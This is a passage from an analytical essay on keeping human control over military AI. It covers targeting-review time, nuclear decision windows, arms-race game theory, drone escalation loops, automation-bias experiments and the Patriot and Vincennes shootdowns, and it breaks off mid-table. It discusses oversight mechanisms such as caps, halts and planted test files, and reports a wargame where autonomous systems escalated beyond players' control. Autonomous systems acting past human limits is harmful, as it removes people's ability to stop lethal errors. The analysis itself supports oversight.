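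The two versions call for different remedies. If officers had 20 seconds, they needed more time or more colleagues. But if commanders had chosen to accept weak evidence, even an officer with an hour would approve the same names, because they would still meet the rule. A log of when each officer opened and closed each file would show how long the reviews took, and the orders would show what threshold of evidence the commanders set.

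### The minutes before a nuclear decision

In the nuclear case, one person makes one decision, so the calculation starts from the flight time of the incoming missile. Detection, assessment, the conference call and the transmission of the order all take up part of that time, and the leader can use only what is left to make the decision.

Flight time depends mainly on distance. Over a short range, where the Earth is nearly flat, a missile on the most efficient path stays up for about √(2R/g) seconds, where R is the range in metres and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For 600 kilometres, roughly the distance from the Pakistani air base at Sargodha to New Delhi, this gives 350 seconds, or just under six minutes. At longer ranges the Earth's curvature adds to the time, so a missile takes about 12 minutes from a submarine 2,000 kilometres away, and about 30 minutes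 to travel the 9,000 kilometres from southern Russia to the silos in Montana. These estimates ignore air resistance and the minutes of powered flight, and a missile on a flatter path can arrive sooner. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoir *An American Life* (1990) that missiles from Soviet submarines off the East Coast could destroy the White House within six or eight minutes, which fits a distance of 600 to 1,000 kilometres.

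Estimates for most of the other stages come from Bruce Blair, a former US missile launch officer who studied these procedures for decades. He said warning crews had three minutes to give a first assessment, the president's briefing might last only 30 seconds, and land-based missiles would leave their silos about five minutes after the order. The one minute allowed for detection is an assumption, since a satellite may not see the missile until it rises above the clouds.

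| Stage (minutes) | Russian silo to US silo, 9,000 km | Submarine to US coast, 2,000 km | Pakistan to New Delhi, 600 km | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 30 | 12 | 6 | Calculated from distance |
| Detection | 1 | 1 | 1 | Assumption |
| Assessment | 3 | 3 | 3 | Blair |
| Conference and briefing, at the shortest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Blair |
| Transmission and launch | 5 | 5 | 5 | Blair |
| Left for the leader | 20.5 | 2.5 | −3.5 | Flight time minus the rest |

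The 20 minutes in the first column is optimistic, because it assumes that the president acts on satellite data alone and that aides reach everyone immediately, perhaps in the middle of the night. Radar detects the warheads much later, and the early American radar line gave only about 15 minutes' warning of a missile from the Soviet Union. A president who waited for radar and a fresh assessment of its data would have about six and a half minutes to decide. Robert Gates, later secretary of defense, recalled in *From the Shadows* (1996) that during a false alarm in 1979 the national security adviser believed the president had three to seven minutes to decide. The table's submarine case is near the low end of that range, and the case of waiting for radar is near the high end.

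The last column applies American procedures to South Asia, because neither India nor Pakistan publishes its own timings. The negative number means that a leader using those procedures could not launch on warning, because the warhead would land before the order had gone through, even if the leader decided instantly. *Early Warning in South Asia* (Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana, 2003) similarly concluded that even a working warning system would leave leaders there almost no time to deliberate. A state in this position can hand the decision to subordinates or machines in advance, or wait for the attack to land and then respond. India's published doctrine of 2003 promises nuclear retaliation only after a nuclear attack, which is consistent with waiting.

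These deadlines apply only to launch on warning. A leader willing to retaliate later with submarines has hours or days to decide, provided that the leader or a lawful successor survives and can still communicate with the submarines.

### Where the saved minutes go

Suppose a program cut the assessment of a submarine attack from three minutes to one. The president would have 4.5 minutes to decide instead of 2.5. But the military could make the deadline two minutes earlier, perhaps to get more missiles out of their silos before the first explosions. The president would then again have 2.5 minutes, and would depend on a quicker assessment.

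The effect could be worse for close neighbours. If new technology cut the whole procedure in the last column from 9.5 minutes to 3.5, an Indian prime minister who previously could not launch on warning would have 2.5 minutes to decide whether to do so. Officers might then start to plan for that option, and the prime minister would face a deadline that did not exist under the slower procedure.

Commands face the same choice in conventional targeting. Language models raised the number of targets Maven could process in a day from about 1,000 to 5,000, Manson told GZERO Media (2026). If a command keeps to 1,000 targets, its people can spend the time saved on checking. If it uses the full 5,000, ten teams on duty around the clock will have 2.9 minutes for each target instead of 14.4. In its revised targeting doctrine of April 2026, the Pentagon leans towards the second course, since it expects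 AI to "increase the tempo of operations", according to NDTV.

Software can also do some of the checking. After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag contradictions, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that they had already caught some anomalies. Targeting experts have suggested automatic comparison with public maps, which might well have flagged the school, since it had its own website. Such tools save time for human control only if a flag blocks a strike on the target until a person has resolved it, because Minab's database also had flags and they did not prevent the strike.

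A commander who wants to protect the time for review can set the minimum time per target first, then use the formula to work out how many targets the staff can handle. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, ten teams working around the clock can review 480 targets a day. To strike a thousand newly found targets in a day, the command would need 21 such teams. With only ten, it would have to leave more than half of the targets for later.

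## Deciding whether to match an opponent's speed

A commander who leaves half the targets for later assumes that the enemy will not gain more from the delay than the commander does. An opponent whose software finds and strikes targets in minutes might destroy the commander's own forces in the meantime. This is the main argument for giving machines more of the decision, and it is right for some kinds of attack.

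### The case for speed

A missile skimming the sea at 300 metres per second will hit a ship 83 seconds after the ship's radar detects it 25 kilometres away. If an officer needs ten seconds to assess and approve each shot, the ship can stop only eight such missiles arriving together. If the missiles fly three times as fast, it can stop only two. An attacker can therefore get through by sending more missiles than the officer has time to assess.

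Jamming strengthens the case for autonomous weapons, because an enemy who cuts the radio link between a remotely piloted drone and its operator may disable the drone. Burgess Laird of the research organisation RAND explains in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that US planners want weapons that can keep operating without that link. They also want swarms of hundreds or thousands of cheap vehicles that coordinate their movements faster than an enemy can react. Such weapons would put fewer crews at risk and need fewer pilots on the ground.

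Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025 that armies have platoons and battalions because no commander could give direct orders to 10,000 soldiers. A swarm, he said, could do without that hierarchy and attack from many directions at once. He also recalled that Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, had asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster.

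Experience so far supports the worry about jamming more than the proposed solution. Newsmax's *New Unit to Speed Pentagon's AI Weapons Effort* (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, describes a Pentagon analysis that found many of the department's new drones and boats would be vulnerable if an enemy jammed satellite navigation and communications. But in field exercises the software frequently failed to identify targets or coordinate the vehicles, and a drone that attacks the wrong target after losing its link is worse than one that flies home.

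### What the Pentagon has decided so far

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change. According to NDTV, the new text says that humans currently initiate actions, and it envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would be a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. The text also suggests that the speed of future war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

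In the same document, the Pentagon concedes that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply any. An appendix adds that automation is no replacement for human thinking. Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This reply doesn't contradict the contested chapter, because it describes the present and the chapter is about the future.

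If the fighting is too fast for a person to start each attack, it will usually be too fast for a person to stop each one. Someone watching can still switch the whole system off, as a ship's captain can with an automatic gun. Such monitoring gives control over a series of attacks rather than each one, and it is worth little unless somebody has limited the series beforehand.

On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply autonomous systems across the armed forces, as The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* reported. The Pentagon hopes to establish it by October 2027, although Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes support in Congress as uncertain. The Pentagon requested about $54 billion for its Defense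 Autonomous Warfare Group in its 2027 budget, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026). The group had previously received about $226 million.

When Hegseth cited the pace of war to justify the command, he mainly meant how fast armed forces buy and adapt equipment. Army Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that he pointed to Ukraine, where both sides keep having to modify their drones. An army can modify its drones every week and still have a person approve every attack, so the need to buy equipment quickly doesn't justify removing that approval. Quick purchasing may still affect human control, because Hegseth wants to test the new systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat. Some weapons could then meet an opponent's machines before anyone has studied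 how the two interact.

### Why both sides may automate when neither wants to

A payoff table illustrates the pressure that Work described. Two states, A and B, each choose between operating at human speed and automating. The numbers are invented. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff is listed first.

| | B keeps human pace | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human pace** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
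| **A automates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps human pace, A gets 4 by automating and 3 by holding back. If B automates, A gets 2 by automating and 1 by holding back. Automating is better for A whatever B does, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. The same is true for B, so both automate and get 2, though each would have gotten 3 if both had held back.

If the lone automator's gain falls from 4 to 2.5, A does best to keep human pace when B does, because it gets 3 instead of 2.5. Mutual restraint is then stable, since neither side gains by abandoning it alone. But mutual automation is also stable, since a state facing an automated opponent still gets 2 by automating and 1 by keeping human pace.

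Which of the two happens depends on what each side expects. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will hold back. Restraint then gives A an average payoff of 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Automating gives 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 0.5*p*. Restraint is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. A state that is 60 per cent sure that its rival will hold back would therefore automate, even though it would prefer that neither did.

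Several things could lower the gain from speed in practice. A fast system may hit friendly forces or civilians, and a rival may copy it within months. Automation may also help defenders more than attackers. Scharre observed that the front lines in Ukraine had become rather static, partly because drones reveal any troops gathering for an assault. But leaders act on the gain they expect, and Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that people tend to overrate a new technology in its early years. They may estimate the gain at 4 when it is actually 2.5. Honest test results can therefore reduce the pressure to race.

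Another way out is to protect the slower side. If a state that kept human pace could expect a payoff of 2.2 against an automated opponent, and a state that automated alone still got only 2.5, restraint would be better whatever the other side did. Dispersed aircraft, decoys, hardened shelters and guns that shoot down incoming missiles all offer such protection. Automating the last line of defence may therefore make it safe enough to keep people in charge of attacks.

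Secrecy has the opposite effect. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) applies the political scientist Robert Jervis's theory that the most dangerous situation is one where attack has the advantage and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Sacks thinks the United States and China are creating that situation by hiding what their autonomous weapons are for. Software is also harder to count than tanks, so neither state can estimate *p* with much confidence.

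Some limits make sense for a state whatever its opponent does. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes a wargame about a crisis in the South China Sea in which both the United States and China had large numbers of uncrewed vehicles. The expert players concluded that Washington should adopt safety rules for such vehicles even if Beijing refused or cheated. Tom Shugart, the retired submarine commander who convened the game, argued that the United States would give up little, because it would probably program its vehicles to follow such rules anyway. His argument supports rules about avoiding collisions, but not limits that might cause a state to lose a battle.

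Between nuclear-armed states, the payoff of 2 for mutual automation may be too high. Horowitz writes that a government might fear losing a conventional war too quickly to make a reasoned nuclear decision. It might then plan to launch nuclear weapons on warning of an attack, or authorise subordinates in advance to use them. Horowitz also presents the counterargument that nuclear war plans already allow for conventional defeat, and expects the danger to be smaller for states confident that their nuclear forces would survive an attack.

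### How two sound systems can escalate

Suppose A and B both patrol a strait with armed drones, and each has programmed its system to keep 20 per cent more in the air than the other. A has ten, so B launches enough to have 12, A raises its number to 14 or 15, and so on. By the thirteenth response, one side has more than 100 drones in the air. If each response takes ten seconds, this happens in a little over two minutes. If officers decide once an hour, it takes 13 hours, which is probably long enough for someone to telephone the other side first.

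The build-up comes from how the two systems interact, not from a fault in either one. A test of either system alone would show it following its instructions perfectly. If A matches each of B's drones with *a* of its own, and B matches each of A's with *b*, every full round multiplies the numbers by *a* × *b*, which here is 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. The build-up grows whenever this product is above 1. If A lowered its factor to 0.8, the product would be 0.96 and the build-up would slowly fade even if B changed nothing. But if B's factor were really 1.5, the product would be 1.2 and the numbers would keep rising. A can't work out from its own program which of these will happen.

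Real systems could also misread each other. Laird suggests that a machine programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might treat an opponent's pause for diplomacy as a chance to attack.

RAND researchers examined the problem in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In their scenario, China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance its power, and all of them had AI and autonomous systems. Yuna Wong, the lead author, recounts in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anyone caring. Instead, the fighting spread until people died, and the first deaths changed the mood of the game. The machines escalated in ways the players didn't expect and couldn't manage.

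Players also switched their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve. This can deter an opponent who knows exactly what the machines will do. Sacks gives the example of a blockade by uncrewed ships that fire on anything crossing an announced line, and considers it most stable when the ships are predictable and the other side believes the announcement. If either condition fails, the other side may test the threat by crossing the line, with fatal results.

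RAND presented the study as exploratory, and one game from 2020 can't show how likely such escalation is. A wargame's designers also decide how its machines behave, and today's systems may behave differently. Horowitz wrote in 2026 that there was still no empirical evidence to settle whether AI makes nuclear crises more dangerous. Still, the game shows a plausible sequence of events that not all of its designers had foreseen.

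### The comparison with the 2010 market crash

The best-documented case of fast systems interacting harmfully comes from finance. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The two US market regulators published their investigation in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010).

An investor set a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose value follows a leading index of American shares. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and then traded them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. The price fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes, according to the passages quoted in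 Mother Jones' *What Caused Flash Crash* (2010).

An automatic rule at the exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover, although the selling program kept running for several more minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. None of this required a malfunction. *The Flash Crash*, a study based on the exchange's detailed trading records, found that the high-speed firms had traded in the same way on the three previous days. It concluded that they did not cause the crash, but that their usual trading had a different effect in an abnormal market.

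The selling program and the fast traders reacted to each other much as the two drone fleets do, so the comparison with war works well for the mechanism, but it is weaker on speed. A trade takes a fraction of a second, while a drone flying at 150 kilometres per hour needs four minutes to cover ten kilometres, and launchers run out of ammunition. People may therefore have time to intervene between exchanges of fire. They have the least time at very short range and in cyberspace, where Scharre expects the fastest and most dangerous adoption of AI.

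The comparison with a stock market crash understates the consequences in war. Share prices recovered the same afternoon, but a sunk ship can't be restored. A stock exchange can also halt all trading at once, while nobody has the power to stop both armies in a battle.

### Where seconds decide the outcome

A commander can sort tasks by asking what would happen if a person took ten minutes longer. A ship under missile attack or a base facing a volley of rockets would be lost, and a computer network might be if an attack were spreading through it. A drone whose link fails in the last few hundred metres is a related case, because it has to steer itself or miss. If a person has already chosen the target, letting the drone finish the attack gives up much less control than letting it look for a new one.

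Waiting ten more minutes to strike a headquarters or an ammunition store usually makes no difference. Software such as Maven has greatly reduced the time needed to prepare such strikes, but most of their deadlines come from the attacker's own plan rather than the enemy's actions. Even the first day of the war in Iran averaged well over a minute per strike, a far slower pace than missile defence.

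More strikes can still have military value. An army that destroys 1,000 missile sites on the first day will face fewer missiles on the second than one that destroys 300. However, an army can get the same result by preparing the targets earlier or employing more reviewers, which a ship with 83 seconds left can't do. Mobile launchers fall in between, because a delay of ten minutes may let one escape or fire. The case for speed is much stronger for a launcher raising its missile than for an empty one parked under a bridge, so a commander should not apply the same rule to both.

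### Keeping fast systems within bounds

Automatic defences against missiles and aircraft have existed since at least the 1980s, mostly within narrow limits. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the urgent change is the spread of modern AI into a wider range of settings than these older systems covered. A force that needs machine speed can try to keep its systems within similarly narrow limits.

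The simplest limit is to allow automatic fire only in defence, against objects already on their way to a target. This rules out autonomous attacks on launchers, even though destroying a launcher may be cheaper than shooting down everything it fires. Defensive fire can still kill friendly forces, as it did in 2003, when American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq and killed three airmen. The limit is failing when the defended zone keeps growing, or when the list of threats expands from missiles to crewed aircraft and then to their bases.

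Limits on area and duration can keep two fast systems from reacting to each other. They can also protect places where an attack might look like the start of a nuclear war. Laird imagines a NATO swarm attacking air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic, and Moscow concluding that its nuclear forces are next. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) proposes automated "firebreaks" to block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. A crude firebreak would be a list of forbidden coordinates. However, a radar on the list could go on guiding missiles against NATO aircraft, and an enemy who learns where a zone ends will operate just outside it. Inspectors should look for timers that officers renew without checking the area again, because eleven such renewals turn a 30-minute limit into a six-hour mission.

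A cap on the number of attacks forces a pause for a human decision, and it can work even if only one side adopts it. In the strait, if A stopped at 30 drones, B's rule would take B to 36 and no further, so A would have to accept being outnumbered by six. A cap suits attacks on land targets better than missile defence, where it is a bad idea because an enemy could use it up with cheap decoys and then send the real missiles. A cap has stopped working if officers raise it within seconds whenever the system reaches it, or if they divide one unit into five and give each the full allowance.

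Automatic halts stop a system when something unexpected happens, such as a sudden rise in its rate of fire, a loss of contact or a strike on a type of object it is not permitted to attack. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, recommends circuit breakers for military AI, modelled on those that stock markets adopted after 2010. A military halt binds only the side that installs it, so the enemy may keep firing or learn to trigger it. The halt should therefore stop attacks but leave close defence running.

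The halt also has to last long enough for its purpose. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee on the market crash thought the five-second pause had worked but could be too short after major news. Five seconds may be enough to break a loop between two programs, but a commander who has to find out what happened will need minutes. The halt no longer gives a person control if crews raise the threshold after a few false alarms, or if the system restarts by default before anyone has decided what to do.

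## Designing the review so that a person can overrule the machine

An automatic halt gives an officer time to decide, and a cap on daily targets gives a reviewer time to read each file. That time is wasted if they can't tell a bad recommendation from a good one, or if they approve everything because refusing causes trouble. Researchers have tested how people use a machine's advice on military tasks, and two shootdowns show how human review can fail in combat.

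### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead a person to act on wrong advice, or to miss a danger because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. Overruling a machine can also be a mistake. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, points out that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle more safely than they can.

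Even an officer with neither tendency has reason to defer to a very accurate machine. Suppose the officer alone judges 90 per cent of targets correctly, the machine judges 99 per cent correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 files they will disagree about 108 times. The machine will be right in 99 of those cases and the officer in nine. An officer who knows these figures will sensibly defer every time, and will let through all nine machine errors that a human might have caught. If the machine were only 80 per cent accurate, they would disagree 260 times and the officer would be right in 180 of them, so the officer would usually be right to object.

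Telling officers to be more sceptical doesn't solve this, because deferring is the better choice on each file. They need a third option, which is to hold the file and look for more evidence. In the example, they would have to examine 108 files to find nine errors, which would take 54 hours at half an hour per file.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen 500 good recommendations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be bad.

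### Experiments on military tasks

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants had ten or seven seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation from a supposed human analyst or AI, which the researchers described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

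Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed 23 per cent of their answers after receiving advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated share was 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent among those with some, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. The evidence for the fall is weaker than for the rise, because three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on a background scale that runs to 1. These figures measure the advice's influence rather than people's errors, because they count every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong.

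In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were of similar age and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers roughly 0.6 times as often as the public. The paper's summary tables put the rates at 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, while its main text gives 6.5 and 11.6 per cent and does not explain the difference, but the ratio is similar in both. The cadets switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for an untested one, whereas the public barely distinguished between the two.

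In the easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of the rounds counted, including those where the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the paper's statistical model estimates that the public followed it 18.2 per cent of the time and the cadets, though better trained, 8.3 per cent, or about one time in twelve.

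The two groups rejected right advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of rounds, which Kahn and colleagues take as evidence that aversion is much more common than automation bias. That conclusion looks shaky because the figures seem to include cadets whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change. Each cadet played five easier rounds, and four of the nine test conditions used an AI, so there should have been about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues count 516, nearly all of them. They also concede that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

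The cadets may also have done better for reasons other than training. They volunteered, they took the test three years after the public did, and they scored 77 per cent in the practice rounds against the public's 52. However, the gap in following wrong advice remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores. In *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), Michael Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military.

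*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, came closer to real targeting. Its two experiments tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a working target-recommendation system. Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from software, especially where many civilians might die. He writes that more detailed information about the target eliminated this gap, but the abstract that Schneier reproduces says only that it reduced the gap. The researchers found no automation bias. The preference for human intelligence is algorithm aversion in the strict sense only if the software is at least as accurate as the officers. Greater willingness to approve strikes is not an improvement if the targets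 are bad.

A smaller Australian experiment found hardly any influence. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, showed 81 trainee officers short video clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops with a rifle, a camera or a phone. The trainees controlled a remote gun and had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips carried AI-style labels, some of them wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the decisions. However, the researchers had warned the trainees that labels could mislead, and with only 81 people the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

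In the Australian clips and the easier aircraft rounds, people could look at the object and judge for themselves. An officer reviewing a file on a suspected fighter often can't, because a photograph doesn't show whether someone belongs to an armed group. The experiments therefore support only the conclusion that people can resist a machine's mistakes when they have evidence of their own.

### Why reports from the field look different

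Officers described approving Lavender's recommendations in 20 seconds, which seems at odds with the wariness of software that military personnel showed in experiments. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that reviews of under a minute probably came from a mix of automation bias, pressure to produce many targets, and fatigue. The experiments involved little of that pressure or fatigue. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the Australian trainees judged 12 clips each. No participant had a queue of several hundred files or a commander waiting for the list, and participants knew that researchers would study their answers.

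An officer who is suspicious of software in a 12-minute survey could still approve everything in the eleventh hour of a shift. Kahn and colleagues note that if senior officers write procedures that direct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with those senior officers, and an experiment on individuals won't detect it. To learn how its own reviewers behave, a command should test them late in a shift, with a full queue and the usual deadline.

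### The Patriot and the *Vincennes*

On 22 March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base, killing both crew. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the Patriot's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

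The computer's criteria for such missiles covered many types from around the world, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not taught them to recognise false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the other aircraft nearby. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

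American reviews reached similar conclusions. A Patriot battery also shot down a US Navy F-18 during the invasion, and the US Army Research Laboratory put friendly aircraft at 18 per cent of the system's engagements, or two out of about 11. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, described the operating protocol as "largely automatic", according to MIT Technology Review. The board wanted operators to have a greater role in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to track everything else in the air. The person in the loop when the Tornado was hit had almost no evidence with which to contradict the computer.

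On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. In the official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the ship's Aegis combat system was never advertised as able to identify an aircraft's type. Aegis did measure the airliner's altitude correctly, but the crew misreported it. The inquiry's findings contradict the account by Kahn and colleagues, who present the shootdown as algorithm aversion and say that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its answer.

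The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared with the Iranian air force. An operator picked up a military identification code and announced that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter. The code may have come from another aircraft on the ground, because he had left his equipment set to query the airport area. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the label. A crewman then reported several times that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although his own console showed it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people reject data that don't fit what they already expect.

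The captain's adviser on air defence could have seen the climb on the console in front of him, but he passed the report on without looking. He later testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. The captain had less than a minute to make the final decision. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the false report might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it probably made no difference, because the aircraft was still heading for the ship and not answering warnings.

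The Patriot crew trusted incorrect output from their machine, while the officers on the *Vincennes* trusted a colleague's report that conflicted with their machine's display. Nobody on the *Vincennes* weighed the display and rejected it, so the failure there was hardly distrust of technology. A review that guards only against excessive trust in software would not have prevented it.

### Choices in designing the review

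A command can require officers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This keeps the recommendation from influencing how they read the evidence and gives them a judgement of their own to compare with it. Every participant in the aircraft experiments answered first, which may partly explain why so few followed wrong advice. But recording a judgement first takes longer, and people who have committed themselves may stick to a wrong answer. Where the software has picked one person out of a population, no officer can repeat the search, but an officer can still judge the resulting file with the machine's score hidden. A command short of time could require officers to record their judgement first for a random tenth of files and for every strike likely to kill civilians.

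A second source helps only if it can fail separately from the first. If each of two sources fails to catch a wrong target one time in ten, both will fail one time in a hundred when their errors are unrelated. If the errors come from an outdated database that both use, both will fail together one time in ten. The NZ Herald reported that Israeli software estimated the number of civilians in an area from drone images and from phones contacting cell towers. A drone misses people indoors and a phone count misses small children, so each can correct the other to some extent. In the Tornado case, two identification checks might have failed together. The Patriot battery lacked the codes for a second type of identification query, which the British inquiry counted as a contributing factor, but if the aircraft's equipment had no power, it might not have answered that query either. Requiring a second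 source has a drawback, because some real targets will have only one. Officers also need to see where each report came from, or they may count one program's output twice.

Explanations give a reviewer something to check, and in *Black Box Warfare* they made people more willing to use the software's advice. They may also make a bad recommendation more persuasive. Romeo and Conti (2025), cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. They favour designs that make users verify the output themselves. A useful screen would therefore show the date and origin of each item and the strongest evidence against the target, rather than just say that the person "matches a known pattern", which the reviewer cannot verify.

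The layout of the display also matters. The large screens on the *Vincennes* could not show altitude as it changed, so the captain relied on what people told him. Crowe recommended looking at a way to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and separating crucial information from the rest. He also wanted senior air-defence officers to confirm any report that changed the picture just as the captain was about to fire. Confirming a report takes a few seconds, and the adviser on the *Vincennes* had that much time.

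Supervisors can also plant errors, inserting files that they know to be wrong, such as a clinic listed as a barracks, to see whether reviewers reject them. This keeps reviewers alert by making errors less rare, and it produces the best available measure of their work. Planting 50 files among every 1,000 real ones adds 5 per cent to the work. A planted file that gets through could lead to a strike, so the system must block these files from reaching any weapon, without marking them in a way the reviewer can see. Reviewers may also learn to spot the planted files, which tend to be cruder than real mistakes. Some officers will resent being tested in wartime, though airport security screeners work under a similar arrangement.

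A second reviewer catches more errors when they work independently of the first. If each of two people independently catches 80 per cent of errors, together they catch 96 per cent, but if the second just follows the first, they still catch only 80 per cent with twice the staff. Each may also be less careful because the other is there. The air-defence adviser on the *Vincennes* was in effect a second reviewer, and he added nothing because he trusted the first. The second person should therefore start from the evidence and not see the first decision until they have made their own. Where staff are scarce, it makes sense to save the second review for crowded areas and for files on which the officer and the machine disagree.

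Limits on workload protect all these methods, because tired reviewers skip steps. A command could cap the files per shift and require breaks. Training more reviewers would be a better response than keeping the same people at their screens to the military objection that targets may escape while reviewers rest. Reviewers' expertise also matters. *Not by widgets alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, reports that after the Patriot shootdowns, the Army laboratory recommended redesigning the automation around effective operator control and reconsidering how much expertise crews needed.

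The review won't work if refusing a target damages an officer's career. To protect officers, the military could let a refusal stand until someone outside the immediate chain of command has reviewed it, and bar superiors from rating officers by how many targets they approve. Timid or lazy officers may then refuse too many targets, and a missed opportunity may lead to deaths on their own side. Commanders can limit this risk by auditing approvals as often as refusals and asking for a short written reason for both, because approving would be easier if only refusals needed one.

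Officers also need to be free to reject a target that the machine identified correctly. Shereshevsky observes that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them. He and Yuval Shany argue that armed forces have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find every target, and that software which produces lawful targets in bulk weakens this restraint. A review that checks only whether the identification is correct will not detect that loss.

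### What to measure

The approval rate is easy to collect but can be misread. In all three cases below, reviewers approve 990 of 1,000 recommendations, a rate of 99 per cent.

| Case | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones rejected | Wrong ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate software, careful reviewers | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Accurate software, reviewers who reject at random | 10 | Usually 0 | Usually 10 |
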